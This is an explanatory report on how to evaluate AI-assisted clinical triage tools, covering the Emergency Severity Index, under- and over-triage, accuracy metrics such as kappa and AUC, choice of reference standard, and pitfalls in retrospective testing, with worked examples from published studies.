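# Evaluating AI-assisted clinical triage: why accuracy before deployment does not establish safety

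## Clinical triage and the AI tools used in it

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it when patients arrive, general practices and telephone lines do it before the patient travels, and radiology departments do a version of it when they choose which scan to read first. Demand for beds and staff often exceeds supply, so some patients have to wait. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, a study of triage errors in US hospitals, links long waits with higher mortality and more readmissions.

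Some triage software now recommends an urgency level to a nurse, some advises patients at home, and some reorders work lists. Anyone who evaluates such a tool first needs to know how nurses triage patients, because the tool is added to a job they already do in a few minutes with very little information.

### What a triage nurse does

A patient who walks into an emergency department usually sees a triage nurse before a doctor. The nurse looks at skin colour, breathing and alertness, asks what brought the patient in (the chief complaint), measures vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, and asks about past illness and current medicines. The nurse then uses this information to assign a triage level, or acuity, usually on a five-level scale where level 1 is the most urgent. The whole process takes three to five minutes according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency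 department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an interview study at two Shanghai hospitals that gives the figure as background and did not measure it.

Most blood results and scans, and the diagnosis, come after triage. Vital signs can be missing too. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) tells nurses not to delay care for a full set of measurements when a patient is visibly deteriorating, so the sickest arrivals may have the least complete records when a tool would read them. Vital signs also need interpretation. A patient on beta blockers, which slow the heart, can be bleeding and still have a normal pulse. Some of what the nurse notices is never entered into the computer. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, found that AI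 tools' inability to take account of non-verbal cues was a major barrier to clinicians' trust in them.

### How a five-level scale works

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which two emergency physicians devised in 1998, is the most common triage scale in the United States. The Emergency Nurses Association, which owns the ESI, says 94% of US emergency departments use it; other researchers say more than 70%. The nurse answers four questions in a fixed order and stops as soon as an answer determines the triage level.

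The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or emergency drugs. If so, the patient is level 1. Otherwise the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk and whether the patient is newly confused or drowsy, or in severe pain or distress. Signs of a stroke, chest pain that suggests a heart attack, and a fever in someone on chemotherapy each lead to level 2.

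For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the department will use before it can discharge, admit or transfer the patient. Two or more mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Several blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets, splints and repeat prescriptions don't count. A 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen will probably need blood tests, fluids and a scan, so is a level 3. A patient who has lost an inhaler and feels well is a level 5.

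For the last question, the nurse returns to the vital signs. If an adult's heart rate exceeds 100, breathing rate exceeds 20 or oxygen saturation falls below 92%, the nurse considers whether the level should be more urgent. Crossing one of these limits does not change the level automatically.

So levels 1 and 2 indicate danger, while levels 3 to 5 largely predict the workload from patients the nurse believes are stable. That mixture is one reason clinicians disagree about what counts as a correct level. Patients are also spread very unevenly across the levels. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) covers 96,071 adult visits to one Brazilian hospital, where nurses put 0.3% of them in level 1, 18% in level 2, 49% in level 3, 31% in level 4 and 1.4% in level 5. Because level 1 is so rare, a tool could misplace every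 level 1 patient in that hospital and still place nearly all patients correctly.

The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale and the Manchester Triage System, which is widespread in Europe, also have five levels, but unlike ESI, they set a maximum wait to see a doctor at each level. According to *Risk of mortality and cardiopulmonary arrest in critical patients*, level 1 patients on the Manchester scale should see a doctor at once and level 5 patients within four hours. "Level 3" therefore means different things on different scales, and a tool's good result on one scale is weak evidence about its performance on another.

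### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the condition requires. The ESI handbook gives the example of a 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. Her complaint alone would put her at level 3. But her heart rate is 120 and her blood pressure is 92/50, which could mean that a pregnancy outside the womb has ruptured and is bleeding internally, so the nurse should move her up to level 2. If she is bleeding and the nurse leaves her at level 3, she waits with the stable patients and is harmed by the delay.

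Over-triage is the opposite error, in which the nurse assigns a more urgent level than the condition requires. Suppose a man with a twisted ankle arrives the same afternoon and rates his pain at ten out of ten. The circulation and feeling in his foot are normal. Under the handbook, the nurse would treat the pain at the desk with ice, elevation and painkillers, then assign level 4 because he needs only one resource, an X-ray. If the nurse instead assigns level 2 on the pain score alone, he gets a bed early and comes to little harm himself. The people behind him in the queue wait longer, and they may include the woman with the abdominal pain. Hinson and colleagues describe over-triage as diverting limited time and resources from the patients most in need. Over-triage is also harder to find afterwards, since no single patient's record will show it.

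*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) measured delays associated with under-triage among 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous diagnoses at 21 California emergency departments. Among patients with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, those whom nurses had under-triaged waited 8.9 minutes longer for a doctor to order a chest scan and spent 64 minutes longer in the department before transfer or admission. For bleeding around the brain, the scan order was delayed by only 2.4 minutes, which the researchers thought might make no clinical difference. The study was observational. Although the analysis adjusted for age, vital signs, chief complaint and many other factors, patients whose illness looks mild may get slower care for reasons other than their triage level.

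### The kinds of tool

The term "AI triage" covers products with little in common. An evaluator can distinguish them by their inputs, their outputs, and who acts on those outputs.

Risk models use the structured data that a nurse records on arrival to suggest a triage level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one in use at three US emergency departments (the paper's author affiliations include a company, Danaher Diagnostics). The model uses age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that the patient will need emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and that the hospital will admit the patient. If either of the first two is high enough, the model recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses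 the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level and a short plain-language explanation, and may assign a different level. This arrangement, in which a clinician sees the recommendation and makes the final decision, is called clinician-in-the-loop review. The model bases its levels on predicted outcomes, whereas a nurse using ESI considers interventions and resources.

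Language models take text as input, either the chief complaint as the nurse typed it or the whole triage note. Most published studies test them on old records, so nobody acts on the output. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested several large language models on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, compared a large language model with two other designs on seven months of records from Lille. Hong and colleagues report that generative models are fast but lean towards over-triage.

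Some products combine the two approaches. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes one such system in nine Shanghai emergency departments. It pulls vital signs from the hospital's records, processes the chief complaint as text and recommends a category to the nurse. It has four categories, although its makers based it on the five-level ESI.

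Patients use symptom checkers themselves. They answer questions on a phone or website, the software advises where to seek care and how soon, and they decide what to do, often with no clinician involved. One systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, includes a study in which 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. It is unclear whether they ignored the advice, found care elsewhere or had never needed an emergency department. In another study in the review, 60% of the users who received needlessly urgent advice intended to follow it.

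*Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reviews a test of the symptom checker Ada on 378 emergency patients. It gives 94.7% as Ada's "agreement" with the Manchester scale in one place and as a measure of safety in another. Only the safety label can be right, because Ada under-triaged 8.9% of the patients, so agreement could not have exceeded 91.1%. The 94.7% excludes only the 5.3% of patients whom Ada's advice might have put in danger.

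The last group of products changes the order of a list rather than assigning levels to patients. Software for emergency lines can analyse a call and alert the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Radiology software can check each head scan for signs of bleeding and move suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. The dispatcher or radiologist would have dealt with the case anyway, so the tool changes the timing. When one scan moves up the list, the scans it passes wait longer.

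### The basic measures

All the usual measures compare a tool's output with a reference standard, which is the judgement or outcome an evaluator uses to score a triage decision as right or wrong. The table shows 100 invented patients, 20 of whom needed urgent care. An invented tool gives each patient a risk of 90%, 50% or 1%, and marks those at 90% or 50% as urgent.

| Predicted risk | Tool's mark | Patients | Needed urgent care | Did not need it |
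|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Urgent | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | Urgent | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 1% | Not urgent | 76 | 4 | 72 |
| Total | | 100 | 20 | 80 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of patients needing urgent care whom the tool marks as urgent. Here it is 16 of 20, or 80%, and the other four patients are under-triaged. **Specificity** is the share of patients not needing urgent care whom the tool marks as not urgent. Here it is 72 of 80, or 90%, and the other eight patients are over-triaged.

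Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the tool's threshold for marking a patient as urgent. If the tool marked only the 90% group as urgent, specificity would rise to 99% and sensitivity would fall to 45%.

**AUC** (area under the curve) measures how well the model ranks patients, regardless of where the line is set. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen urgent patient above a randomly chosen non-urgent one. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The urgent patient has the higher risk in 1,215 of them and the two tie in 346. Counting each tie as half gives 1,388 out of 1,600, or 0.87. Moving the line can change the number of missed urgent patients from four to eleven without changing the AUC, so AUC alone doesn't show how many people a department would leave waiting.

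**Calibration** is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. Of the ten patients at 90%, nine needed urgent care, and of the 14 at 50%, seven did, so the predictions for both groups match the outcomes. A risk of 1% among the remaining 76 patients implies fewer than one urgent case, but there were four. A nurse who trusted the 1% would have been falsely reassured about the four patients the tool missed. AUC cannot reveal this fault because it uses only the order of the risks, not their size.

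**Kappa** measures agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The tool and the reference standard agree on 16 + 72 = 88 patients. The tool marks 24% of patients as urgent and the standard marks 20%, so they would agree by chance on (0.24 × 0.20) + (0.76 × 0.80), or about 66%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65. A tool that marked nobody as urgent would agree with the standard on 80 patients but have a kappa of zero. For comparison, Hinson and colleagues cite published kappas from 0.46 to 0.91 between people applying ESI to the same patients.

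### The stages of evaluation

A full evaluation runs through five stages, each of which answers its own question.

1. A **retrospective test** runs the tool on records of patients whose care is already over. Do its outputs match the reference standard on past data?
2. A **silent trial** runs it on live patients while its output stays hidden from the staff who treat them. Does it perform as well on the data that a working department produces, at the moment of decision?
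3. **Supervised live use** shows the output to clinicians, who keep the final decision. What do they do with the recommendations, and do they decide better with them?
4. A **comparative trial** sets care with the tool against care without it. Do patients get faster or safer treatment?
5. **Monitoring** continues for as long as the tool is in use. Does it still work as patients, staff and software change?

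Few tools have evaluation results from every stage. Abdalhalim and colleagues found six studies that met their criteria. Only two of the six tools ran in real time, and none of the studies reported testing on data from an outside hospital.

### Accuracy and safety

An analyst can calculate a triage tool's accuracy by comparing its outputs on a dataset with a reference standard, without visiting the hospital. Safety depends on how the tool, the staff and the department work together after an output appears.

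The California study illustrates this, although it involved no AI. Nurses made a serious triage error with 16% of the patients with a major heart attack, giving them only a middle level of urgency. Sax and colleagues found that this led to no meaningful delay. The times to key orders differed by less than a minute between the under-triaged patients and the others, and the typical order for a heart tracing came in under five minutes for both groups. This is probably because every department in the study had a protocol for triage nurses to obtain a heart tracing quickly, whatever the urgency level. There was no such protocol for aortic dissection, and under-triaged patients with that condition did face delays.

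A tool can also correctly recommend level 2 for the woman with the abdominal pain without benefiting her, because the nurse may overrule it or no bed may be free. The Emergency Nurses Association acknowledges that some level 2 patients will have to wait for a bed, and reports that nurses in crowded departments have tended to assign levels according to the space available.

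## Deciding what counts as a correct triage decision

According to the paper *Pediatric emergency triage systems*, there is no gold standard for a patient's true urgency, so researchers use substitutes such as admission, intensive care, death or expert opinion. An evaluator has to choose one of these as the reference standard, and that choice can change whether a recommendation counts as correct.

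Suppose a busy nurse recorded level 3 for the woman with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 120, and a tool recommended level 2. Two senior nurses who read the triage note a month later also chose level 2. But a scan had found no bleeding, and she had gone home the same evening. The tool's recommendation was correct if the standard is the senior nurses' judgment, but it was over-triage if the standard is the recorded level or whether she went on to need admission, surgery or intensive care.

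### The level the nurse recorded

Almost every visit already has a recorded level, so an analyst can use this standard to score a tool on a hundred thousand old visits without taking up any clinician's time. The score measures how closely the tool's decisions match those of the department's nurses, so it measures correctness only if the nurses were correct.

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 California emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. The researchers compared the triage level nurses recorded at each visit with the care the patient went on to receive, and judged 32.2% of the levels wrong. They classed 28.9% of visits as over-triaged and 3.3% as under-triaged. Yet nurses had assigned level 1 or 2, the two most urgent levels, to only 65.9% of the patients who needed a critical intervention. The others included stroke patients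 at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients at level 3 with septic shock who needed a ventilator.

Other studies report different rates, but none is low. In the Brazilian hospital that Hinson and colleagues studied, physicians rescored each patient at the end of the visit, when they knew the outcome, and found 16,426 of the 96,071 initial levels (17%) wrong. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,564 children's visits for behavioural health problems and classed 57% as over-triaged and 8% as under-triaged.

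A model trained to match recorded levels learns these errors. They follow patterns, so they don't partly cancel out in training as random errors would. In California, the risk of under-triage was 18.5% higher for Black patients than for White patients after adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses and many other factors, and 30% higher for patients taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, another drug that lowers blood sugar. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) analysed 418,025 stays at one US academic centre and found that patients aged 80 and over had about twice the risk of death or early intensive care of patients aged 18 to 64 at the same levels. A tool that copied those levels perfectly would get a perfect score when tested against them, but would leave the oldest patients waiting too long.

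The test would also give a better tool a lower score. By the California researchers' standard, a tool that made no mistakes would have agreed with the nurses on at most 67.8% of visits.

A tool can also disagree with a nurse because the nurse had information that the tool lacked. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, a preprint by Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), compared two tools meant for patients to use before they reach hospital. One was a general language model with written instructions, and the other combined a statistical model with fixed yes/no questions. On 10,030 past emergency visits, the language model matched the recorded triage level 57.5% of the time and the other tool 42.8%. But the nurses had looked at the patients and measured their vital signs, and the tools had neither source of information. Heerschap and colleagues therefore warn that a tool that disagrees with the recorded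 level is not necessarily wrong.

Grading the tool only on the information it received tests its reasoning, but not whether its advice is safe for the patient. If the woman with abdominal pain types in only her symptoms, level 3 is a reasonable answer to what she typed, but she will still wait too long. So the evaluator has to decide which of the two to test. A hospital that plans to let patients act on the advice needs to know whether it is safe.

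### The judgement of experts

An expert panel can correct the nurse's mistakes, provided its members see what the nurse saw and don't know what happened next. More than 75% of the studies in an earlier review of triage accuracy relied on expert opinion of some kind, according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*.

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) is a good example of the method. The study tested a tool on 236 visits to a Hong Kong emergency department. For each triage note, the tool looks up relevant parts of the local triage guideline and similar cases among 3,000 past visits, then passes both to a language model, which assigns one of five categories. Nobody had checked the categories of those past cases, so the tool can also pick up recorded errors this way. Two nurses with more than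 ten years of emergency experience independently categorised all 236 patients from the information available at triage, without seeing the original category. A third senior nurse settled their disagreements.

The tool gave the same category as the panel for 80.2% of patients, compared with 54.2% for the same language model without the look-up. Its weighted kappa with the panel was 0.902, slightly above the 0.887 between the two nurses, and Wong and Wong conclude that the tool agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. This comparison slightly favours the tool, because each nurse would also agree better with a consensus she had helped to form than with the other nurse.

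Expert review is slow and expensive, so these studies are small. It also has weaknesses that more money won't fix. Experts who work from notes can't see that a patient is grey and sweating unless somebody wrote it down. Experts with the same training may miss the same things, and those who have seen the tool's answer tend to shift their own towards it.

Some teams avoid the problem with notes by having the expert examine the patient. Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026), in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, had paediatric specialists assess 1,505 children in a Turkish emergency department within 15 to 30 minutes of arrival, before any test results. The language model ChatGPT 4o chose the same triage level as the specialist for 76.1% of the children, compared with 53.1% for the triage nurses. But Aygun and colleagues did not measure how often two specialists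 would agree about the same child. That rate matters because 76.1% would be close to the best any tool could do if specialists agreed on 80% of children, but well short of it if they agreed on 95%.

### What happened to the patient afterwards

Developers can build a model to predict patients' outcomes instead of the triage levels nurses assign, as Levin and colleagues describe. Outcomes seem more objective, because a patient either went to intensive care or didn't, but someone still has to decide which outcomes show that a patient was urgent on arrival.

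For the California study, five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses ranked drugs, procedures and transfers by how critical they were, then wrote rules for each triage level. A level 3 patient who needed an intervention from the top two ranks counted as under-triaged. A level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two types of resource counted as over-triaged. The team used more than 400 patient records to revise the rules, then had pairs of clinicians review 200 more without seeing the computer's classifications. The clinicians agreed with the computer in 96% of cases. Most disagreements involved things the database recorded poorly, such as pain, long specialist consultations and social problems.

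The same rules did less well when Sax and colleagues applied them to a different group, 5,929 patients with heart attacks and other dangerous diagnoses. The rules classed 36.7% of these patients as under-triaged, but nurses had given only 20.8% of them level 3 or lower. At least 939 of the 2,175 "under-triaged" patients must therefore have had level 2, which most people would call urgent.

This can happen because the rules include a time limit. Arrival in the catheter laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked heart arteries, counts as a level 1 event within the first hour and a level 2 event after that. A heart attack patient whom the nurse places in level 2 therefore counts as under-triaged if he gets there in 55 minutes but correctly triaged if it takes 65, so a faster hospital's triage scores worse on this measure.

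The over-triage labels were even worse. Two physicians who read a sample of the records agreed with fewer than half of the labels. Some patients had been diagnosed in the ambulance, were correctly assigned level 1, and passed through the department too quickly to receive critical treatment there. Under the rules, that lack of treatment counted as evidence that they hadn't been urgent, so they were labelled over-triaged. Sax and colleagues dropped all 118 over-triaged patients from the analysis.

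A more fundamental objection to using outcomes is that a patient can be urgent on arrival and still turn out to be fine. Heerschap and colleagues decided against outcomes for this reason, and because good treatment can prevent a bad outcome and admission depends partly on local habits. In the Turkish study, 69 of the 129 children whom specialists placed in level 2 went home. If admission were the standard, all 69 would be counted as false alarms, and few emergency physicians would agree with that.

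Wong and Wong used both standards, so their study allows a direct comparison. They grouped the 226 patients with enough follow-up by outcome. Thirteen showed signs of life-threatening illness, had emergency surgery or died early. Another 117 needed substantial treatment or admission, and 96 needed neither. The tool placed 124 of the 130 sicker patients in categories 1 to 3, while the nurses who had originally triaged them placed 117 there. The expert panel judged that every patient the tool placed in the non-urgent categories belonged there, but judged by outcomes, six of 83 did not.

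The panel may have missed something in those six notes, or there may have been nothing in them to find. The outcomes alone can't show which, so the sensible next step is to have someone read the six records. For most evaluations of a triage tool, an expert panel is the better main standard because it judges the decision on what was knowable at the time. Outcomes are better used as a check on the panel.

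### One Finnish test, three very different figures

Even after choosing a standard, an evaluator must decide how far a tool can depart from it before the answer counts as wrong. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes a test of Omaolo, a Finnish symptom checker, on 877 assessments of walk-in patients at 18 health centres. A nurse's assessment was the reference standard. Omaolo agreed exactly with the nurse in 53.7% of cases, under-triaged 17.2%, and was "safe" in 97.6%. All three figures describe the same 877 assessments:

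| Omaolo's advice compared with the nurse's | Assessments | Share | Counted as safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same urgency | 471 | 53.7% | Yes |
| More urgent | 255 | 29.1% | Yes |
| Less urgent, but within the limits the researchers allowed | 130 | 14.8% | Yes |
| Non-urgent or self-care when the nurse said urgent | 21 | 2.4% | No |

The first row shows exact agreement. The last two rows together show the 151 assessments in which Omaolo under-triaged the patient. The safe rate counts every row except the last, so it includes 130 of those 151 assessments.

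The definition has some basis, since advice to see someone tomorrow instead of today is often harmless. When the Finnish researchers reviewed the 21 unsafe assessments individually, they found no case in which patient safety had suffered. But the definition doesn't penalize excessive urgency, so a symptom checker that told all 877 people to go straight to an emergency department would have been rated 100% safe despite being useless for triage.

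The systematic review included only tests on real primary care patients as they sought care, not tests on old records or written cases. It found four, all of tools that followed fixed rules or decision trees, so it provides no evidence on the safety of machine learning or generative AI in this setting. The four studies also measured different things. A Canadian study reported 2% under-triage but counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm, so its figure is more comparable to Omaolo's 2.4% than to its 17.2%. A Dutch study assessed only whether the patient should call a doctor, and compared the app's answer with a nurse's for just 126 of its 4,456 respondents. A US study measured emergency department visits within 48 hours.

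When the reviewers pooled the three studies that used clinicians as the standard, they estimated a safe rate of 90.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.9% to 99.5%. They call the result exploratory, and the interval is too wide for the estimate to be of much use. The four studies reported no serious adverse events caused by a tool, but they did not assess adverse events.

### Why a high kappa can hide dangerous errors

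Many triage studies report a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The usual version, quadratic weighting, penalizes errors by the square of their distance, so an error of two levels is penalized four times as heavily as an error of one level. This is better than treating all errors alike, but the penalty doesn't depend on where on the scale the error falls. Moving a patient from level 1 to level 3 carries the same penalty as moving one from level 3 to level 5.

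Suppose a department sees 1,000 patients, and its expert panel puts 5 in level 1, 180 in level 2, 490 in level 3, 310 in level 4 and 15 in level 5. Tool A puts the five level 1 patients in level 3 and matches the panel on everyone else. Tool B puts those five in level 1 but moves 50 level 4 patients up to level 3. Tool A's quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.98 and Tool B's is 0.95. A hospital that compared the tools on kappa alone would buy Tool A, which would leave all five of the most urgent patients in the waiting room. Even if Tool A sent those five to level 5, its kappa would be 0.93.

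As with plain accuracy, level 1 patients are too rare to bring the figure down. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, made the same argument about studies of nurses, and added that weighted kappa gives little weight to one-level disagreements. The labels that researchers attach to kappa values don't reveal this problem either. *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage*, a Korean study, describes agreement of 0.83 between nurses and experts as excellent, using a rule of thumb that counts values from 0.75 up as excellent, and Tool A would also meet that standard.

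The choice of weights also changes kappa. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* reports a kappa of 0.70 for its Thai patients with linear weights and 0.78 with quadratic weights. Some researchers have tried to weight disagreements by how dangerous they are. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* uses a kappa that most heavily penalizes disagreements on the most urgent levels. That's an improvement, but a count of the missed level 1 and 2 patients is easier to interpret correctly.

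Other summary figures can hide the same problem. Heerschap and colleagues also report "acceptable" accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it matches the recorded level or is one level more urgent. Their language model scored 86.1% on this measure, but it gave a less urgent level, nearly always level 2, to 67.1% of the patients whom nurses had recorded as level 1. The other tool put 45.1% of these patients in level 3 or a less urgent level.

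### Weighting errors by harm

If missing a critically ill patient is worse than raising a false alarm, the score should reflect that, but it is hard to decide how much worse. In the Turkish study, ChatGPT 4o agreed with the specialists more closely (kappa 0.69) than Grok 3, another language model, did (kappa 0.31). But ChatGPT 4o missed 22 of the 129 level 2 children, while Grok 3 missed only three. Grok 3 also raised more false alarms, marking 213 other children as critical, compared with 27 for ChatGPT 4o.

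Grok 3 found 19 more critical children than ChatGPT 4o but raised 186 more false alarms, or about ten for each additional child found. These figures include only errors that cross the line between level 2 and the rest. Grok 3 did better only if missing a critical child is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. A quiet department might accept ten false alarms to find one more critical child, but in a department with no free beds, the false alarms might delay care for other critical children.

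Wong and Wong built a harm index on this principle. They gave 5 points for placing a patient from the sickest group in a non-urgent category, 2 points for doing so with a patient from the middle group, and 1 point for placing a patient who needed little care in an urgent one. None of the three systems made the 5-point error, so the totals depend on the other two:

| | Nurses | Language model alone | Language model with look-up |
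|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-group patients placed in non-urgent categories | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Low-need patients placed in urgent categories | 18 | 30 | 19 |
| Total harm at 2 points and 1 point | 44 | 46 | 31 |
| Total harm at 3 points and 1 point | 57 | 54 | 37 |

With the published weights, the nurses did slightly better than the language model alone. If the penalty for the middle error is 3 points instead of 2, they did slightly worse. The data can't show which weight is right. The tool with the look-up comes first either way, which is more persuasive than its score on any one set of weights, although its advantage over the nurses could still be chance (it did better on 14 patients, worse on 8 and the same on 204). Readers can check this because Wong and Wong published the counts. They couldn't test other weights if a study published only the final index.

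### Fixing the standard in writing

All of these choices can change a tool's score, and a team that makes them after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the ones that make the tool look best. Wong and Wong chose four combinations of outcome and urgency cut-off in advance and reported them all. But they grouped the five categories into three bands afterwards, and their main figures for under-triage and over-triage depend on those bands. This makes the figures weaker evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong.

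The evaluator should write the standard down, date it and have the clinical lead sign it before anyone runs the tool. For a tool that recommends ESI levels to nurses, the main part could be quite short:

Two senior triage nurses will assign a level to each patient from the information recorded at triage. They will not see the original level, the tool's level or anything that happened later. A third nurse will settle disagreements. Under-triage means that the tool assigns level 3, 4 or 5 to a patient whom the nurses place in level 1 or 2. Over-triage means the reverse.

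The document also needs to cover cases that are hard to score. Ten of the Hong Kong patients left before a doctor saw them, so they had no outcome to score. Other patients arrive with a diagnosis from the ambulance crew, transfer to another hospital or get worse in the waiting room. If outcomes serve as a check on the panel, the document should list each outcome with its time limit, and someone should first test the definitions on a few dozen records. Sax and colleagues found the fault in their over-triage labels by reading only 50 records.

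The evaluation plan should state that the team will report the full table comparing the tool's levels with the panel's, the agreement between the two nurses, and the number of level 1 and 2 patients missed. It should also give any harm weights, who chose them, and the smallest acceptable number of very sick patients. The Hong Kong study had 13 patients in its sickest group, and no system sent any of them to a non-urgent category. But a tool that sends one in five such patients to a non-urgent category would, by chance, send none of the 13 there about one time in twenty.

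The evaluator can test the scoring rules on two imaginary tools, one that puts every patient in level 1 and one that puts every patient in level 3. If either scores well, the rules need revising.

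## Testing on historical records and scripted cases

Once a team has defined what counts as a correct decision, it can begin with a retrospective test. This is inexpensive, puts nobody at risk and can expose a bad tool within days, but a careless test can make a bad tool look good.

### Setting up a test on records

Before testing, the evaluator fixes the software version, the threshold and, for a language model, the exact instructions and settings. If developers keep adjusting the tool during the test, the results won't apply to any single version that a hospital could install.

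The test records must be separate from the records the developers used to build the tool. Many teams split one dataset at random, which is the weakest method. A patient who visits every month will probably appear in both parts, and so will notes written by the same nurses with the same habits of wording. Splitting by time is better, for example by building the tool on visits from 2023 and 2024 and testing it on visits from 2025. The evaluator should also hold back at least one whole hospital, because patients and record-keeping differ between sites. With a commercial language model, the hospital can't know exactly what text the model learned from, so the safest test visits are those that took place after the model's training data ends.

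The Lille study shows why separate records matter. Lansiaux and colleagues built three models, URGENTIAPARSE (the language model), EMERGINET and TRIAGEMASTER, on records from 526 patients and validated them on records from 131 others. A panel of senior emergency physicians provided the reference standard.

| Model | Accuracy on training patients | Accuracy on validation patients | Published agreement with the panel |
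|---|---|---|---|
| URGENTIAPARSE | 100% | about 50% | 90.0% |
| EMERGINET | 85% | 60% | 82.0% |
| TRIAGEMASTER | about 75% | 72% | 55.4% |

URGENTIAPARSE had memorised its training patients, a fault called overfitting. It was right for about half of new patients, slightly worse than the 54% it would have got right by putting everyone in the most common category. Yet the study ranked it first of three models overall, and ranked the model that did best on new patients last.

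The headline figure of 90.0% seems to include the training patients. They made up 80% of the sample, and combining 100% accuracy on them with 50% on the validation group gives exactly 90% (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%). The published sensitivity for urgent patients is also based on 90 people, the number in the whole dataset, while the validation group had only 19. Including the training patients doesn't explain TRIAGEMASTER's 55.4%, which is below both its training and validation accuracies. Lansiaux and colleagues report the overfitting and conclude that the model isn't ready for use, but a reader who saw only the 90% would not know that.

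The Lille sample also includes only 657 of the 73,236 patients who came to the department in those seven months, because fewer than ten volunteer nurses recorded their conversations, probably at calmer times. Only four of the 657 were in the most urgent category. An evaluator should use every visit in a period, and count and explain any exclusions.

### Using only what the nurse knew

The tool should be given only the information that was available when the nurse chose a triage level. This is hard to ensure because a hospital database stores data from the whole visit together. MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of about 425,000 emergency stays at a Boston hospital, has one table for triage and another for vital signs taken during the stay, according to *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in language models. An analyst who uses the second table may give the tool a blood pressure reading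 from two hours after the nurse's decision.

Free text can reveal even more. If the notes for the woman with abdominal pain include "gynaecology on the way", the tool can infer from that entry alone that she is in danger. Staff may also correct the chief complaint after a doctor's examination, so even that field can contain information that wasn't available at triage. The analyst should check the time of every entry and remove any made after the triage decision.

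Evaluators should leave missing values in place, because deleting incomplete records may remove some of the sickest patients. They can also remove a few values on purpose to see how the tool performs without them. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested models on missing data and on data that differed from their training data. Language models were more robust than conventional machine learning, but the study also raised concerns about bias by sex and race.

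### Fixing the threshold in advance

A model that estimates a patient's risk needs a threshold above which it marks the patient as urgent. The team should choose that threshold on the development data and then apply it unchanged to the test data. If they choose it after seeing the test results, they will pick the one that happened to work best on those patients, and the tool will probably do worse on new patients.

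For TRIAGEMASTER, Lansiaux and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the F1-score, a common summary measure in machine learning. The F1-score is TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)), where TP is the number of urgent patients the model finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of urgent patients it misses. This counts a false alarm and a missed patient equally, which few emergency departments would accept. It would be more sensible to decide first what share of critically ill patients the tool must find, then choose the threshold that achieves this on the development data, and finally check whether the department could handle the number of alarms.

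The results should include the full table of the tool's levels against the reference standard, not just a single accuracy figure.

### The arithmetic of rare emergencies

Suppose 300 of a department's 10,000 visits are by critically ill patients. A tool that flags nobody is 97% accurate because it is right about the other 9,700 visits. A second tool, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, finds 240 of the 300 critically ill patients and raises 970 false alarms. Its accuracy is 89.7%, lower than that of the tool that finds no one. About four in five of its alarms are false, even with a specificity of 90%.

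Written cases usually create the reverse problem, because researchers include many emergencies on purpose. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89.11% for six models on 50 written cases. Half of those cases needed immediate emergency care, so a rule that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The same rule would be right for only 3% of the 10,000 visits above, so readers need to know the mix of patients to interpret an accuracy figure.

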